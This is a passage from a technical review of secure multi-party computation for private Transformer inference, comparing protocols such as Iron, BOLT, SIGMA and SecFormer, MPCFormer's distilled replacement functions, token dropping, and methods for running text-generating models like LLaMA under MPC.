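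The encryption scheme works on whole polynomials, and Iron arranges the numbers so that one polynomial multiplication yields many entries of a matrix product. For example, to find the inner product of (1, 2) and (5, 6), the parties write the first vector backwards as 2 + t and the second as 5 + 6t. The product is 10 + 17t + 6t², and the coefficient of t is the inner product, 1·5 + 2·6 = 17. By packing blocks of a matrix into each polynomial, Iron cuts the traffic for matrix products about eightfold compared with the best earlier method. It also computes softmax, GELU and LayerNorm precisely enough to keep the model's original accuracy.

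Iron was still very slow. In *BOLT*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran their own implementation of Iron on BERT-base over a 100-megabit connection with an 80-millisecond delay. Processing one text took 216 minutes and 281 gigabytes of communication, and the non-linear functions took up more than three quarters of Iron's running time.

BOLT packs the ciphertexts more tightly, so fewer slots are sent empty. It also uses 2.3 to 9.3 times fewer rotations, which are slow operations that line up numbers within a ciphertext. It approximates GELU with a degree-four polynomial, rearranged to need about half the usual multiplications. Pang and colleagues report 10.9 times less traffic than Iron, a speedup of 4.8 to 9.5 times, and accuracy comparable to the original model's.

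These gains come only partly from better protocols. BOLT also ranks tokens by their attention scores, using a sorting method that hides the order, and drops the less important ones. It then fine-tunes the model to make up for the difference between secure and ordinary arithmetic, so it still needs task data. Cutting Iron's traffic by a factor of 10.9 would leave about 26 gigabytes, but *EncFormer* lists 63.6 gigabytes for BOLT, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports 58 gigabytes from its own run. These higher figures are probably for BOLT without token dropping. If so, better protocols cut Iron's traffic by a factor of four to five, and dropping tokens more than halved what was left.

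In the polynomial example above, the server returns three coefficients but the client needs only one. According to Zeng and colleagues, BumbleBee reduces this waste by gathering the useful coefficients from several ciphertexts into one before sending them. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BumbleBee's GELU as four pieces with polynomials of up to degree six, the same form as PUMA's. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) presents a later system, BLB, which merges neighbouring linear operations so that the parties convert less often between ciphertexts and shares. The paper reports 21 times less traffic for BLB than for BOLT.

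*EncFormer* collects the figures from the original papers for BERT-base and 128 tokens:

| System | Time at 1 gigabit/s, 0.3 ms delay | Time at 100 megabits/s, 80 ms delay | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 |
| BLB | 2.5 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 |

The data column leaves out the conversions between ciphertexts and shares, which add roughly a tenth more data. The times come from different machines, which affects the ranking. When Ma and colleagues ran both BOLT and BumbleBee on their own processors, BOLT took between 4.9 and 5.9 minutes and BumbleBee took 4.8.

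Inference without a helper therefore takes minutes per text, and replacing functions can still save much of that time. Liu and Liu (2023) replaced functions in a model with ones that are faster to compute securely in this client-server setting, and report that the model ran about five times faster than Iron with very little loss of accuracy.

### Comparisons from pre-made keys

SIGMA (2024) makes the comparisons themselves more efficient. It uses function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, into two keys, one for each party. Neither key alone reveals which function was split. When both parties apply their keys to the same public input, they get shares of the function's value.

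To test whether a secret x is negative this way, take shares modulo 100 again, where 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers. Suppose x = 3 and a dealer has chosen the random mask r = 61. The parties reveal only the masked value, 3 + 61 = 64, from which they learn nothing about x. Adding 61 moves the negative range from 50–99 to 11–60, so x is negative exactly when the masked value lies between 11 and 60. The dealer builds this shifted range into the two keys. Each party applies its key to 64 on its own computer, and they get shares of 0, meaning "not negative". The parties exchange one masked number instead of using CrypTen's seven rounds, but every comparison needs a new mask and new keys.

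Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA on BERT-base with one recent graphics card for each party, and compared it with their own system, FuseFSS. In PUMA, the parties compute both polynomials for GELU and discard at least one. In FuseFSS, one set of keys gives the parties shares of the coefficients for the piece that applies, so they evaluate only one polynomial. A compiler produces the keys from a short description of each function, whereas SIGMA has a separate handwritten protocol for each one. Shen and colleagues also select the coefficients before evaluating the polynomial, but without a dealer.

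| Text length | System | Time (s) | Data sent by each party (GB) | Keys (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | SIGMA | 1.61 | 1.06 | 18.1 |
| 128 tokens | FuseFSS | 1.15 | 0.89 | 13.7 |
| 512 tokens | SIGMA | 7.69 | 8.55 | not listed |
| 512 tokens | FuseFSS | 5.32 | 6.33 | not listed |

These times include very little network delay. Ma and colleagues estimate that FuseFSS would take 3.4 seconds to process a 128-token text over a link of one gigabyte per second, and 9.9 seconds over a slower link with a delay of 4 milliseconds. When they ran the models in the protocol's fixed-point arithmetic without retraining, accuracy on four GLUE tasks stayed within 0.25 points of the original for BERT-base and 0.24 for BERT-large. FuseFSS uses the same approximations as SIGMA, so its speed does not come from cruder ones.

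SHAFT (2025) computes softmax in a constant number of communication rounds, while the usual search for the largest score takes more rounds as the text gets longer. Ma and colleagues tried to run it on GPT-2, but SHAFT's software did not work with their graphics cards, so they give no direct comparison.

### What replacement can still save

On CrypTen, softmax and GELU took 86% of the time for a 512-token text, which is why replacing them helped so much. In FuseFSS, with 128 tokens, softmax and GELU take 203 of 1,150 milliseconds, or 18%. Even if Quad and 2Quad took no time, the run would be only 1.2 times faster. For SIGMA, the maximum speedup is about 1.5 times. Li and colleagues measured a 2.2-times speedup at 128 tokens, but lost about five points on CoLA and RTE. With fast comparisons, a provider would accept similar losses for a much smaller speedup.

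The case for replacing the original functions is stronger for long texts and slow networks. With 512 tokens, the two parties in FuseFSS exchange about 12.7 gigabytes, compared with 82.9 for the original functions on CrypTen and 6.5 for MPCFormer's replacements. Better protocols achieve most of the reduction, but the quadratic replacements still need only about half as much communication as FuseFSS. The estimates by Ma and colleagues imply about 1,100 rounds per text at 128 tokens. With a delay of 0.2 seconds per round, the parties would spend nearly four minutes waiting. Part of that wait comes from the search for each row's largest score, which 2Quad avoids. In FuseFSS, this search is the slowest part of softmax, taking 77 of 160 milliseconds.

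The other drawback is that a dealer has to make and deliver 13.7 gigabytes of keys for every 128-token text, more than PUMA's parties exchange in an entire run. Zeng and colleagues warn that traffic from work done before the input arrives can make up most of the total and should be included in comparisons. Quad and 2Quad would need no comparison keys.

The systems also require different amounts of trust. Cheng (2025) groups MPCFormer, Iron, SIGMA, BOLT and BumbleBee together as two-party protocols, but only MPCFormer and SIGMA depend on a dealer. Removing the dealer therefore accounts for part of the gap between one second and several minutes. Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise, while MPCFormer keeps them secret.

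For a provider that can use a dealer and fast graphics cards, the accurate protocols are the better choice on short texts, because they need no training and lose almost no accuracy. Without a dealer, softmax and GELU are still slow enough that replacing them may be worth a separate round of training for each task. Replacing GELU is harder to justify than replacing softmax. GELU takes only 43 of FuseFSS's 1,150 milliseconds, so replacing it with Quad could save at most 4% of the run time, and Quad does the most damage when a model trains on labels alone.

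## What is gained by combining distillation with better protocols?

MPCFormer runs an altered model on CrypTen's protocols, while PUMA runs the original model on new protocols. *SecFormer* combines the two approaches. It replaces softmax with 2Quad and distils the altered model as MPCFormer does, but it keeps an accurate GELU and adds faster protocols for GELU, LayerNorm and division. Its version of BERT-base averages 78.8 over five GLUE tasks, compared with 75.4 for MPCFormer's version and 79.7 for the original. SecFormer takes 19.5 seconds to process a 512-token text, compared with 18.6 for MPCFormer.

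### GELU with two comparisons

PUMA's GELU needs three comparisons per input. *SecFormer* needs only two because it approximates the error function inside GELU, which is nearly flat on both sides. With u = x/√2, the error function becomes −1 below u = −1.7 and 1 above u = 1.7. As a result, GELU is exactly 0 for x below about −2.4 and exactly x above about 2.4. Between the two limits, the parties add up seven sine waves:

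f(u) = β₁ sin(πu/10) + β₂ sin(2πu/10) + … + β₇ sin(7πu/10)

The coefficients β are public and run from 1.258 for the first wave to 0.118 for the seventh. At u = 1 the sum is 0.863, and the true value is 0.843.

Sines are useful here because two parties can compute them in one round with a dealer's help. The dealer picks a random t and gives the parties shares of t and of the sines and cosines that depend on it. The parties reveal only δ = u − t, modulo 20, because all seven waves repeat every 20 units. They then use the identity

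sin(πu/10) = sin(πδ/10)·cos(πt/10) + cos(πδ/10)·sin(πt/10)

Both parties know the factors that contain δ and hold shares of the factors that contain t, so they need no more messages. The same δ works for all seven waves. For example, if u = 1 and t = 15, then δ is −14, which is 6 modulo 20. The formula gives 0.951 × 0 + (−0.309) × (−1) = 0.309, which is the sine of π/10.

The algorithm printed in the paper contains a degree-seven polynomial instead of the sines. The measured traffic of about 7,550 bits per input equals that of two comparisons, two multiplications and one revealed number, so the experiments probably used the sines. On BERT-base, this GELU took 8.1 seconds and used 17.8 gigabytes of data, about half the time and 62% of the data that PUMA's GELU needed in the same library. Its average error for inputs between −5 and 5 is 0.005, compared with 0.003 for PUMA's.

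### Division without a first guess

*SecFormer* divides using a method that Robert Goldschmidt described in 1964, instead of Newton's method, which needs an exponential for its first guess. To compute p/q, it multiplies both numbers by 2 − q, which leaves the fraction unchanged and moves q closer to 1, then repeats with the new values. For 0.2/0.5, the numerator goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.375 and 0.398, approaching the quotient, 0.4. The parties can do both multiplications in the same round, so 13 steps take 13 rounds, compared with 36 for CrypTen's reciprocal.

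The method works only if q starts between 0 and 2, so the parties first divide it by a public constant, which takes no communication. For 2Quad the constant is 5,000, which suits short texts but not long ones. For example, in a row of 512 scores that are all 0, the shifted squares add up to 12,800, or 2.56 after scaling, and the iteration diverges. A provider could fix this by choosing the constant according to the text's length, which is public.

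LayerNorm's inverse square root works in a similar way, with a factor of (3 − q)/2. For q = 0.25, the successive estimates are 1.375, 1.738, 1.951 and 1.998, and the true answer is 2. Eleven steps take 22 rounds, whereas the square root and division in CrypTen's LayerNorm together take 54. The new protocol reduced LayerNorm's time on BERT-base from 6.5 to 1.5 seconds but barely changed its traffic, so most of the speedup must come from the smaller number of rounds.

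### How close is the race with MPCFormer?

The table gives average scores over QNLI, CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE.

| Model | Original | Quad and 2Quad, labels only | Quad and 2Quad, distilled | GELU and 2Quad, labels only | GELU and 2Quad, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 79.7 | 48.0 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| BERT-large | 82.1 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 79.6 | 80.8 |

A model with an accurate GELU beats MPCFormer's distilled model even when trained on labels alone, by half a point on BERT-base and more than 23 points on BERT-large, where MPCFormer's model still scores 0 on CoLA after distillation. The distilled model with an accurate GELU has its largest drop on RTE with BERT-large, where the score falls from 75.5 to 72.6.

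The speeds are nearly tied partly because the comparison uses different protocols. An accurate GELU takes 7.8 seconds longer than Quad, but the faster LayerNorm and division protocols save 6.8 seconds. MPCFormer's model would speed up just as much with those protocols and take about 11.8 seconds, so an accurate GELU makes the run about 65% longer.

The gap also widens on slow networks. *SecFormer* reports tests on a fast link, where sending extra data takes little time. Its version of BERT-base needs 23.6 gigabytes of traffic per text, which would take about 31 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection. MPCFormer's version needs 6.5 gigabytes, which would take about nine minutes.

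The BERT-large times of 39.1 and 37.8 seconds are less reliable. BERT-large applies GELU to 2.67 times as many numbers as BERT-base, but the measured GELU traffic is exactly twice as large. The test probably used too narrow a feed-forward layer. If so, an accurate GELU on the real model would take about a third longer than reported.

### Which replacement can distillation repair?

*SecFormer* attributes MPCFormer's collapse on BERT-large to Quad. Its results show that removing Quad fixes the problem, but not that Quad alone causes it. *MPCFormer* combined Quad with 2ReLU in its own GLUE tests of BERT-large, and the distilled model lost only 0.7 points. Quad can therefore work in a 24-layer model if the softmax replacement is milder. Neither paper tested BERT-large with Quad and the original softmax.

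Liu, Guan and colleagues (a third group) tested that combination on BERT-base in *A Fast and Secure Transformer Inference Scheme with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, published in a Chinese computing journal in 2024. They distilled models with several combinations of functions, including the division-free ones explained below. The speedups are for 128-token texts, with three parties on a local network running SecretFlow-SPU, the library PUMA uses.

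| Attention weights | Activation | Speedup | SST-2 | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | GELU | 1 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 63.2 |
| Softmax | Quad | 1.42 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 65.3 |
| 2Quad | Quad | 1.84 | 91.8 | 84.5 | 59.2 |
| Division-free softmax | GELU | 1.17 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 61.4 |
| Division-free softmax | Quad | 1.63 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 47.3 |
| Division-free 2Quad | Quad | 2.26 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 54.9 |

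When the model keeps softmax, distillation recovers all the performance lost to Quad on all three tasks. Before distillation, the same model scored 50.9 on SST-2 and 4.2 on STS-B. Also replacing softmax with 2Quad lowers scores by more than four points on the two small tasks. Li and colleagues similarly found that, after distillation, Quad alone reduced performance very little, while both replacements together reduced it much more.

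On BERT-base, distillation can repair the damage from either replacement alone, but it works less well when both are present. Small differences between these scores mean little. On QNLI, CoLA and RTE, the distilled model with only 2Quad averages 71.0 in the tests by Li and colleagues and 72.4 in *SecFormer*'s, although both groups trained it in nearly the same way.

If a provider replaces only one function, the better choice depends on the library. On CrypTen, replacing softmax with 2Quad saves three times as much as replacing GELU with Quad for 128-token texts. On SecretFlow-SPU, Quad alone gives a speedup of 1.42, compared with 1.20 for 2Quad alone. A provider using SecretFlow-SPU would therefore do better to replace GELU and keep softmax, the opposite of *SecFormer*'s choice, at least for short texts.

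### Removing the last division

2Quad still divides each squared score by the row's total, which takes most of its rounds. Liu and colleagues replace this total with a number that depends only on the length of the text. They ran a model on GLUE texts of various lengths, recorded the average total for each length n, and fitted a curve:

total ≈ 84.07 × n^0.717

For 128 tokens, the curve gives about 2,730. Both parties know the number of tokens, n, so dividing by this value takes no communication. But the weights no longer add up to exactly one. If a row's squares add up to 3,000 instead of 2,730, its weights total 1.10. The group's division-free softmax uses the same method with a different curve.

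Distillation adapts the student to this in two stages, with ten epochs on the attention matrices and hidden states and five on the outputs. Converting the model for SST-2 took five and a half hours on one older GPU.

The paper's main result, a 2.26-fold speedup with no loss of accuracy, holds only for SST-2, the largest of the three datasets. On STS-B the score falls by 7.7 points. On RTE it falls by 8.3 points to 54.9, barely above the 52.7 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The curve may also be inaccurate for long texts, because the group fitted it to texts of up to about 70 tokens.

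Removing the normalization entirely is worse. Scaling attention multiplies the raw scores by the value vectors and divides by n, so it uses no non-linear function. On SST-2 it scored 50.9% even after distillation, no better than guessing.

### Choosing a function for each attention head

Scaling attention does much better on small images. In *MPCViT*'s tests on CIFAR-10, a model that used it in every head scored 91.5%, compared with 92.7% for softmax. Scaling attention also took about an eighth of the time 2ReLU attention needed. *MPCViT* therefore looks for the heads that can do without an accurate function.

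Their search begins with 2ReLU in every head and gives each head a number α between 0 and 1. During training the head outputs a mixture:

α × (2ReLU attention) + (1 − α) × (scaling attention)

The training objective adds a penalty proportional to α times the measured running time of the head's attention. In heads that gain little from 2ReLU, α drifts towards 0. After 300 epochs, the provider keeps 2ReLU in a chosen share of heads with the highest α and uses scaling attention in the rest. In these models, the middle layers mostly kept 2ReLU, while the first and last layers mostly switched to scaling attention.

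The provider then trains the chosen design from random weights with three goals: predict the labels, match the teacher's outputs, and match the teacher's vectors after the last layer. The teacher is the same model with softmax. With 2ReLU in 70% of the heads, the results were:

| Training goals | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 93.38 | 59.02 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 94.18 | 62.39 |
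| Labels and teacher's last-layer vectors | 94.12 | 62.26 |
| All three | 94.27 | 63.03 |

Either distillation objective alone provides most of the gain. MPCFormer uses targets in every layer, but these results suggest a student may not always need them. However, these image models have only seven or nine layers and no pre-training to preserve, so the result may not carry over to BERT.

With 2ReLU in 10% of the heads, the distilled model was 1.9 points more accurate on Tiny-ImageNet than the softmax model and ran 6.2 times faster. The extra accuracy probably comes from distillation, which adds four points in the table, and not from the faster attention. The model found by the search was 1.3 points more accurate and 2.9 times faster than a model with 2Quad attention.

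MPCViT+, an extension of MPCViT, also removes GELU for some tokens. For those tokens, the two matrices of the feed-forward network have no function between them and can merge into one smaller matrix, so the parties compute fewer matrix products.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use linear attention in *MLFormer*, which avoids computing a score for each pair of tokens, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the input. They report a 79% speedup over softmax attention on CrypTen for images of 1,024 patches.

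### Low-degree polynomials without a teacher

*DegreeSpar* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the functions just as drastically but retrains on labels alone, without distillation. It uses the BumbleBee system in the two-party setting without a dealer.

They start from accurate approximations and lower the degree of the polynomials. For softmax they approximate the exponential by repeated squaring, as CrypTen does, but with as few as two squarings:

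eˣ ≈ (1 + x/4)⁴

Approximating e^x with two squarings gives 0.063 at x = −2, less than half the true value of 0.135. Using two squarings instead of six reduced the measured time for the exponentials from 34.8 to 13.3 seconds. For GELU, replacing a sixth-degree polynomial with a second-degree one reduced the time from 31.0 to 7.6 seconds.

Using these approximations directly lowered the accuracy of a 12-layer image Transformer from 81.40% to 78.12%. Two changes to training brought it back to 81.28%. The first adds small random errors to the attention scores in the range where the exponential is least accurate, so the model learns not to depend on exact values there. The second smooths the joins between the pieces of the GELU approximation during training, so the gradients don't jump. Neither change adds computation at inference.

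MPCFormer's Quad is also a second-degree polynomial, but training with it on labels alone failed badly. The DegreeSpar version probably avoids this because it uses its quadratic only for inputs near zero and outputs exactly 0 or x elsewhere, which keeps its slope bounded. This fits the view that exploding gradients cause the trouble with Quad. However, the comparisons that choose which piece to use take 4.1 of the 7.6 seconds.

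Later in the training, a penalty pushes the degrees lower still. When a token or a column of the feed-forward network no longer contributes, the provider removes it along with its matrix products. The parties rank the tokens under MPC and keep a fixed number of them in each layer, so neither party learns which ones remain. Cai and colleagues report these results for BERT-base at 100 megabits per second with a 10-millisecond delay:

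| Task | Tokens | Original score | Simplified score | Original time (s) | Simplified time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64 | 58.80 | 58.06 | 241 | 59 |
| SST-2 | 128 | 91.74 | 92.68 | 604 | 111 |
| MNLI | 256 | 84.69 | 83.82 | 1,729 | 261 |
| IMDb | 512 | 92.65 | 91.40 | 5,577 | 1,035 |

The accuracy losses are small partly because Cai and colleagues allowed a drop of at most 1.5 points on text tasks and tuned the amount of simplification to that limit. Training takes one to six hours on modern GPUs. Private inference on a 512-token film review still takes 17 minutes.

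### Dropping tokens with no training at all

*SecDTD*, from a partly overlapping team, drops tokens as the text passes through the model, without changing the model's functions or weights. BOLT had already done this, but it ranked tokens by the exponentials computed inside softmax, so the parties had to do most of softmax's work before they could drop any. That order makes sense in ordinary inference, where 73% of the work comes after attention, but less so under encryption, where only 34% does.

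The new method ranks tokens by the raw scores, before softmax. It rates each score x by how far it falls below the largest score in its row:

(x − max) / max²

The parties already compute the row's maximum for softmax, so the rating adds little work. They then find the median rating and drop the half of the tokens rated below it. A full sort of 256 ratings takes 4,608 comparisons under MPC. The new protocol finds the median by repeatedly comparing every rating with the average of the remaining candidates, and took 339 to 598 comparisons in tests.

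Dropping tokens at three hand-picked layers shortened a 128-token MRPC text to 64, 32 and finally 16 tokens. The F1 score was 90.57, compared with 90.53 for the full text. Over eight GLUE tasks, the largest drop in score without retraining was 0.93 points, on QQP and MNLI. BERT-base ran 2.4 to 4.5 times faster on BOLT and 1.9 to 4.2 times faster on BumbleBee. With five epochs of optional fine-tuning, more tokens could be dropped, which raised the speedup on RTE from about 3.5 to 4.0 times.

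This is a better trade-off than MPCFormer's 2.2-fold speedup and 2.5-point loss on GLUE, although the systems start from different baselines. The trade-off depends on the type of task, however. All eight tasks need one answer per text, so the model can discard most of the words along the way, which it could not do if it had to label every word.

### Do the savings add up?

Combining 2Quad, shorter texts and simpler arithmetic may not multiply their speedups, because some of these methods interfere with each other. *SecDTD*'s token rating adds little computation only because softmax already needs each row's maximum. 2Quad's main advantage is that it avoids finding that maximum, so a model that used both would have to find it just for the rating.

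Lower-precision numbers raise a similar problem. Each comparison and multiplication takes less work, and *SecFormer* suggests them as a possible next step. But Zeng and colleagues warn that low precision adds other work during inference, because the parties must convert shares between short and long formats and truncate them more often.

Errors also accumulate when methods are applied one after another. Cai and colleagues applied three published methods in sequence to an image Transformer, to simplify its functions, reduce its tokens and shrink the model. They set each method to make as large a reduction as their own training had. The resulting model scored 76.41%, compared with 80.20% for the original and 80.12% for the model they produced by making all three changes in a single training run.

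## Does the approach work for models that generate text?

Unlike BERT, a chatbot or coding assistant runs once for every token it writes, so its running time under MPC is divided differently. Researchers have run models of about seven billion parameters with MPC, but each token takes roughly a minute or more. Distillation still helps with some changes to the model, but it has not made MPCFormer's quadratic functions work in text-generating models, where two separate attempts to use them failed.

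### One pass per token

A text-generating model works in two stages. In prefilling, it processes the whole prompt at once and chooses the first new token. In decoding, it processes the token it has just chosen, chooses the next one, and repeats this until it produces an end marker. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. The model stores them in a KV cache, and at each decoding step it computes a query, a key and a value for the new token alone.

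Under MPC the parties can keep this store in secret shares. Several other costs grow, however.

Matrix products need much more communication per token in decoding than in prefilling. To multiply token vectors by a weight matrix, the parties mask both and exchange the masked copies. In prefilling, one masked copy of the weights serves every token in the prompt, but in decoding the parties exchange the whole copy again for each new token. LLaMA-2-7B has feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, so each exchange should take about 0.72 gigabytes. In *Comet*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 345 gigabytes for one such matrix in each of 32 layers over 16 tokens, or 0.67 gigabytes per exchange. The weights never change, so the parties could in principle keep the masked copy and use fresh randomness only for the token vectors.

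The same group found that matrix products caused 60% of the traffic when OPT-6.7B, another open model, generated 16 tokens after a 512-token prompt. Non-linear functions caused 31%, the only part of the traffic that MPCFormer's replacements reduce.

Communication rounds also add up, because the parties must finish each token before starting the next. In *MERGE* (AAAI 2024), Liang, Wang and colleagues ran the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on CrypTen with a sequence of 128 tokens. Softmax accounted for only 0.5% of the traffic but 34% of the 1,328-second runtime.

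Looking up each token's vector in the word table took another 24% of that run. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and the parties exchanged about 0.56 gigabytes per token, roughly a masked copy of the whole table. The parties must also choose each new token secretly, by finding the highest score the last layer gives to any entry in the vocabulary. Finding the largest of 50,257 scores takes 16 stages of comparisons, or 112 rounds at CrypTen's seven per comparison.

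Finally, a chatbot has no single task to distil on, unlike MPCFormer's classifiers. It has to answer questions about anything, so the provider needs training text on a much wider range of subjects.

### A seven-billion-parameter model in 2023

Dong and colleagues used PUMA to run LLaMA-7B, which they described as the first model of that size evaluated under MPC. Each of the three parties had a server with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and the network delay was 0.1 milliseconds.

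| Input tokens | Tokens written | Time (s) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 365 | 3.9 |

The second token added 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic, which is more data than the first token needed. These runs sent about 0.22 gigabytes per token processed, so the second token required about as much traffic as a fresh pass over all nine tokens. The parties apparently did not reuse the stored keys and values.

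In the example Dong and colleagues give, PUMA generated exactly the same tokens as the unprotected model. They also measured perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word (lower is better), on three sizes of GPT-2. The largest difference from the unprotected model was 0.02, on a score of about 10. Accurate protocols therefore work for text generation without retraining, as they do for BERT. However, even a short reply would have taken hours.

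### Skipping the word lookup

MERGE removes two of the sources of overhead above by changing how the model generates text. Normally the model turns its last layer's output vector into a token, then looks up that token's vector to use as the next input. Liang and colleagues use the output vector itself as the next input. The parties no longer need a lookup for each new token, and they can choose tokens while the next pass is running.

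MERGE's second change is to replace each layer's attention weights with a fixed matrix, the average of the weights that the original model produced on the training texts. The model then no longer computes softmax, and several neighbouring weight matrices can be merged into one before inference begins.

When Liang and colleagues fed output vectors back into GPT-2 without retraining, its score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, fell from 0.44 to 0.07 on a dialogue task. They therefore retrained it for 50,000 steps to make each output vector point in the same direction as the vector of the correct next token. They also trained it to predict that token when random noise had corrupted the input vectors, so that small errors would not build up as the model wrote. The paper calls this weighted distillation, but the printed training objective has no term that compares a student with a teacher.

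GPT-2 took 171 seconds to process a sequence of 128 tokens, compared with 1,328 seconds on plain CrypTen, a 7.75-fold speedup. The speedup was 10.9-fold for T5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, and 26.5-fold for a sequence of 512 tokens. Each change alone made GPT-2 less than twice as fast, because the work that the other change would have removed still took time.

The loss of quality depends on the task. On the dialogue task, BERTscore, which uses BERT's vectors to compare the meaning of two texts, fell from 0.924 to 0.898. This drop is larger than it looks because even the broken model without retraining scored 0.686, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence containing given words, METEOR, which measures how well the output matches reference sentences, fell from 0.30 to 0.15.

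### Moving work outside the protocol

Marill instead moves as much of the model as possible outside MPC. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*. The team includes Dacheng Li and Hao Zhang, who also worked on MPCFormer. Marill relies on the fact that many providers fine-tune an open model on private data, so only the weights that fine-tuning changes need protection.

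Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the whole model has to run under MPC. Fine-tuning only a few scattered weights would hardly help, because neither side may see a value that depends on both the user's text and a private weight. Every softmax or activation function after that point would also have to run under MPC. Marill therefore changes the model in three ways.

The provider can freeze the model's public lower layers and fine-tune only the top ones. The user downloads the lower layers, runs them and the word lookup on their own machine, and starts the secure protocol from there. If the provider fine-tunes 13 of 26 layers, the secure part takes about half as long, and with four layers it takes about a sixth as long. Running the lower layers is extra work for the user, but much less than taking part in MPC for the same layers. Deleting layers does not work as well as freezing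 them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the fully fine-tuned model solved 61%, a model with half its layers frozen solved 56.7%, and one with half its layers removed solved 49.4%.

**Separate adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices A and B. Developers usually add AB to W after training, which makes every weight private. Rathee and colleagues keep them apart and compute

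X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B

Since W is public, each party multiplies its share of X by W without sending anything. Only the products with A and B need secure multiplication. For a 3,200 by 3,200 matrix and adapters of width 64, this reduces the secure multiplications per token from 10.2 million to 0.41 million, a factor of 25. The reduction helps most without a dealer, where multiplications took 92% of the prefilling time. In that setting, prefilling ran 4.9 times faster and decoding 2.2 times faster.

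**Merged heads.** The number of softmax operations depends on the number of attention heads, not on their width. Marill merges several heads into one wider head, so it keeps all the weights but computes fewer softmaxes. The merged head adds up the scores of its members and applies one set of attention weights to all their values:

softmax((Q₁K₁ᵀ + Q₂K₂ᵀ)/√(2d)) · (V₁ next to V₂)

This loses the differences between the members' attention patterns, so it matters which heads the provider merges. When Rathee and colleagues merged heads in groups of four, the model solved 57.9% of the HumanEval problems if they grouped heads with similar patterns, and 50.0% if they grouped neighbouring heads. With three quarters of the heads deleted instead, it solved 49.4%. With 2,048 input tokens, merging made prefilling 2.1 to 2.4 times faster in the dealer and three-party settings.

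### How Marill uses distillation

The teacher is the open model after ordinary fine-tuning on the private data. The student is the altered model. For frozen layers and separate adapters, one stage of training is enough, because both keep what the model learned in pre-training. The student minimizes

0.5 × KL(student's and teacher's next-token probabilities) + 0.5 × (error on the true next token)

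KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term uses the real training text as labels, which MPCFormer's objective leaves out.

A student with merged heads needs an earlier distillation stage in which it matches the teacher's attention outputs and hidden states in every private layer, much as in MPCFormer. Unlike MPCFormer's student, it can't match the attention matrices, because it has fewer of them than the teacher.

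Rathee and colleagues tested three tasks. For code, they fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For chat and for translation from German to English, they used OpenLLaMA, an open model with three billion parameters. The table shows how much of the fully fine-tuned model's score each version kept.

| Change | Code | Chat | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers frozen | 93% | 93–100% | 93–100% |
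| Separate adapters | over 95% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Heads merged | 95% | 87% | 92% |
| Frozen layers and merged heads | 91% | at least 83% | at least 88% |
| Frozen layers and separate adapters | large drop | large drop | no large drop |

According to the paper's summary, Marill makes inference 3.6 to 11.3 times faster than standard fine-tuning, with 2.4 to 6.9 times less traffic, while typically keeping over 90% of the performance. Those figures do not all describe the same model. The 11.3-fold speedup almost certainly comes from combining frozen layers with separate adapters in the setting without a dealer, where adapters alone give a 4.9-fold speedup and freezing half the layers roughly doubles that. This combination loses a lot of quality on code and chat. Frozen layers with merged heads are a safer choice, and on code they made prefilling 4.8 times faster in the other two settings.

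The method also depends on a good open model for the task. A provider that trained its own model from scratch and wants to keep all of it private can only use the merged heads.

### What happened to MPCFormer's quadratics

Rathee and colleagues also tried MPCFormer's replacement functions in the code model, with both stages of distillation.

| Replacement | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
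| Activation function by ReLU | 61% |
| Softmax by 2ReLU | 59.8% |
| Activation function by Quad | 31.7% |
| Softmax by 2Quad | 0% |

Training diverged with 2Quad. Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 with 2Quad did not converge on any of their three tasks, despite layer-by-layer distillation. 2ReLU trained without trouble in their tests too, and it scored slightly higher than the original model on the dialogue task.

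The cause isn't certain, but one possibility is 2Quad's masking fault, which puts nearly all the attention on the tokens that a mask should hide. BERT masks only padding, but a text-generating model must hide the later tokens in almost every row, so an uncorrected mask would ruin nearly all of its attention. 2ReLU doesn't have this fault, which would explain why it works. Masking can't explain the result for Quad, whose steep slope also caused trouble in BERT.

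2ReLU is therefore the replacement that also works for text generation. Alone, it made the code model about twice as fast. Combined with frozen layers and merged heads, it made prefilling 6.9 times faster and reduced traffic by a factor of 8.5, and the model still solved 56.7% of the problems. Replacing the activation function with ReLU did not reduce accuracy but saved at most 10%.

### Less work for each token

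Newer systems mostly leave the functions alone and look for computation that a model can skip.

*MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shortens the row of attention scores that each new token needs. After prefilling, the parties add up how much attention each prompt token received and discard the keys and values of the tokens that received the least. With LLaMA-2-7B, they could discard almost 60% of the keys and values with no loss of quality. At each later step, the parties select a small part of the remaining keys and values to suit the new token.

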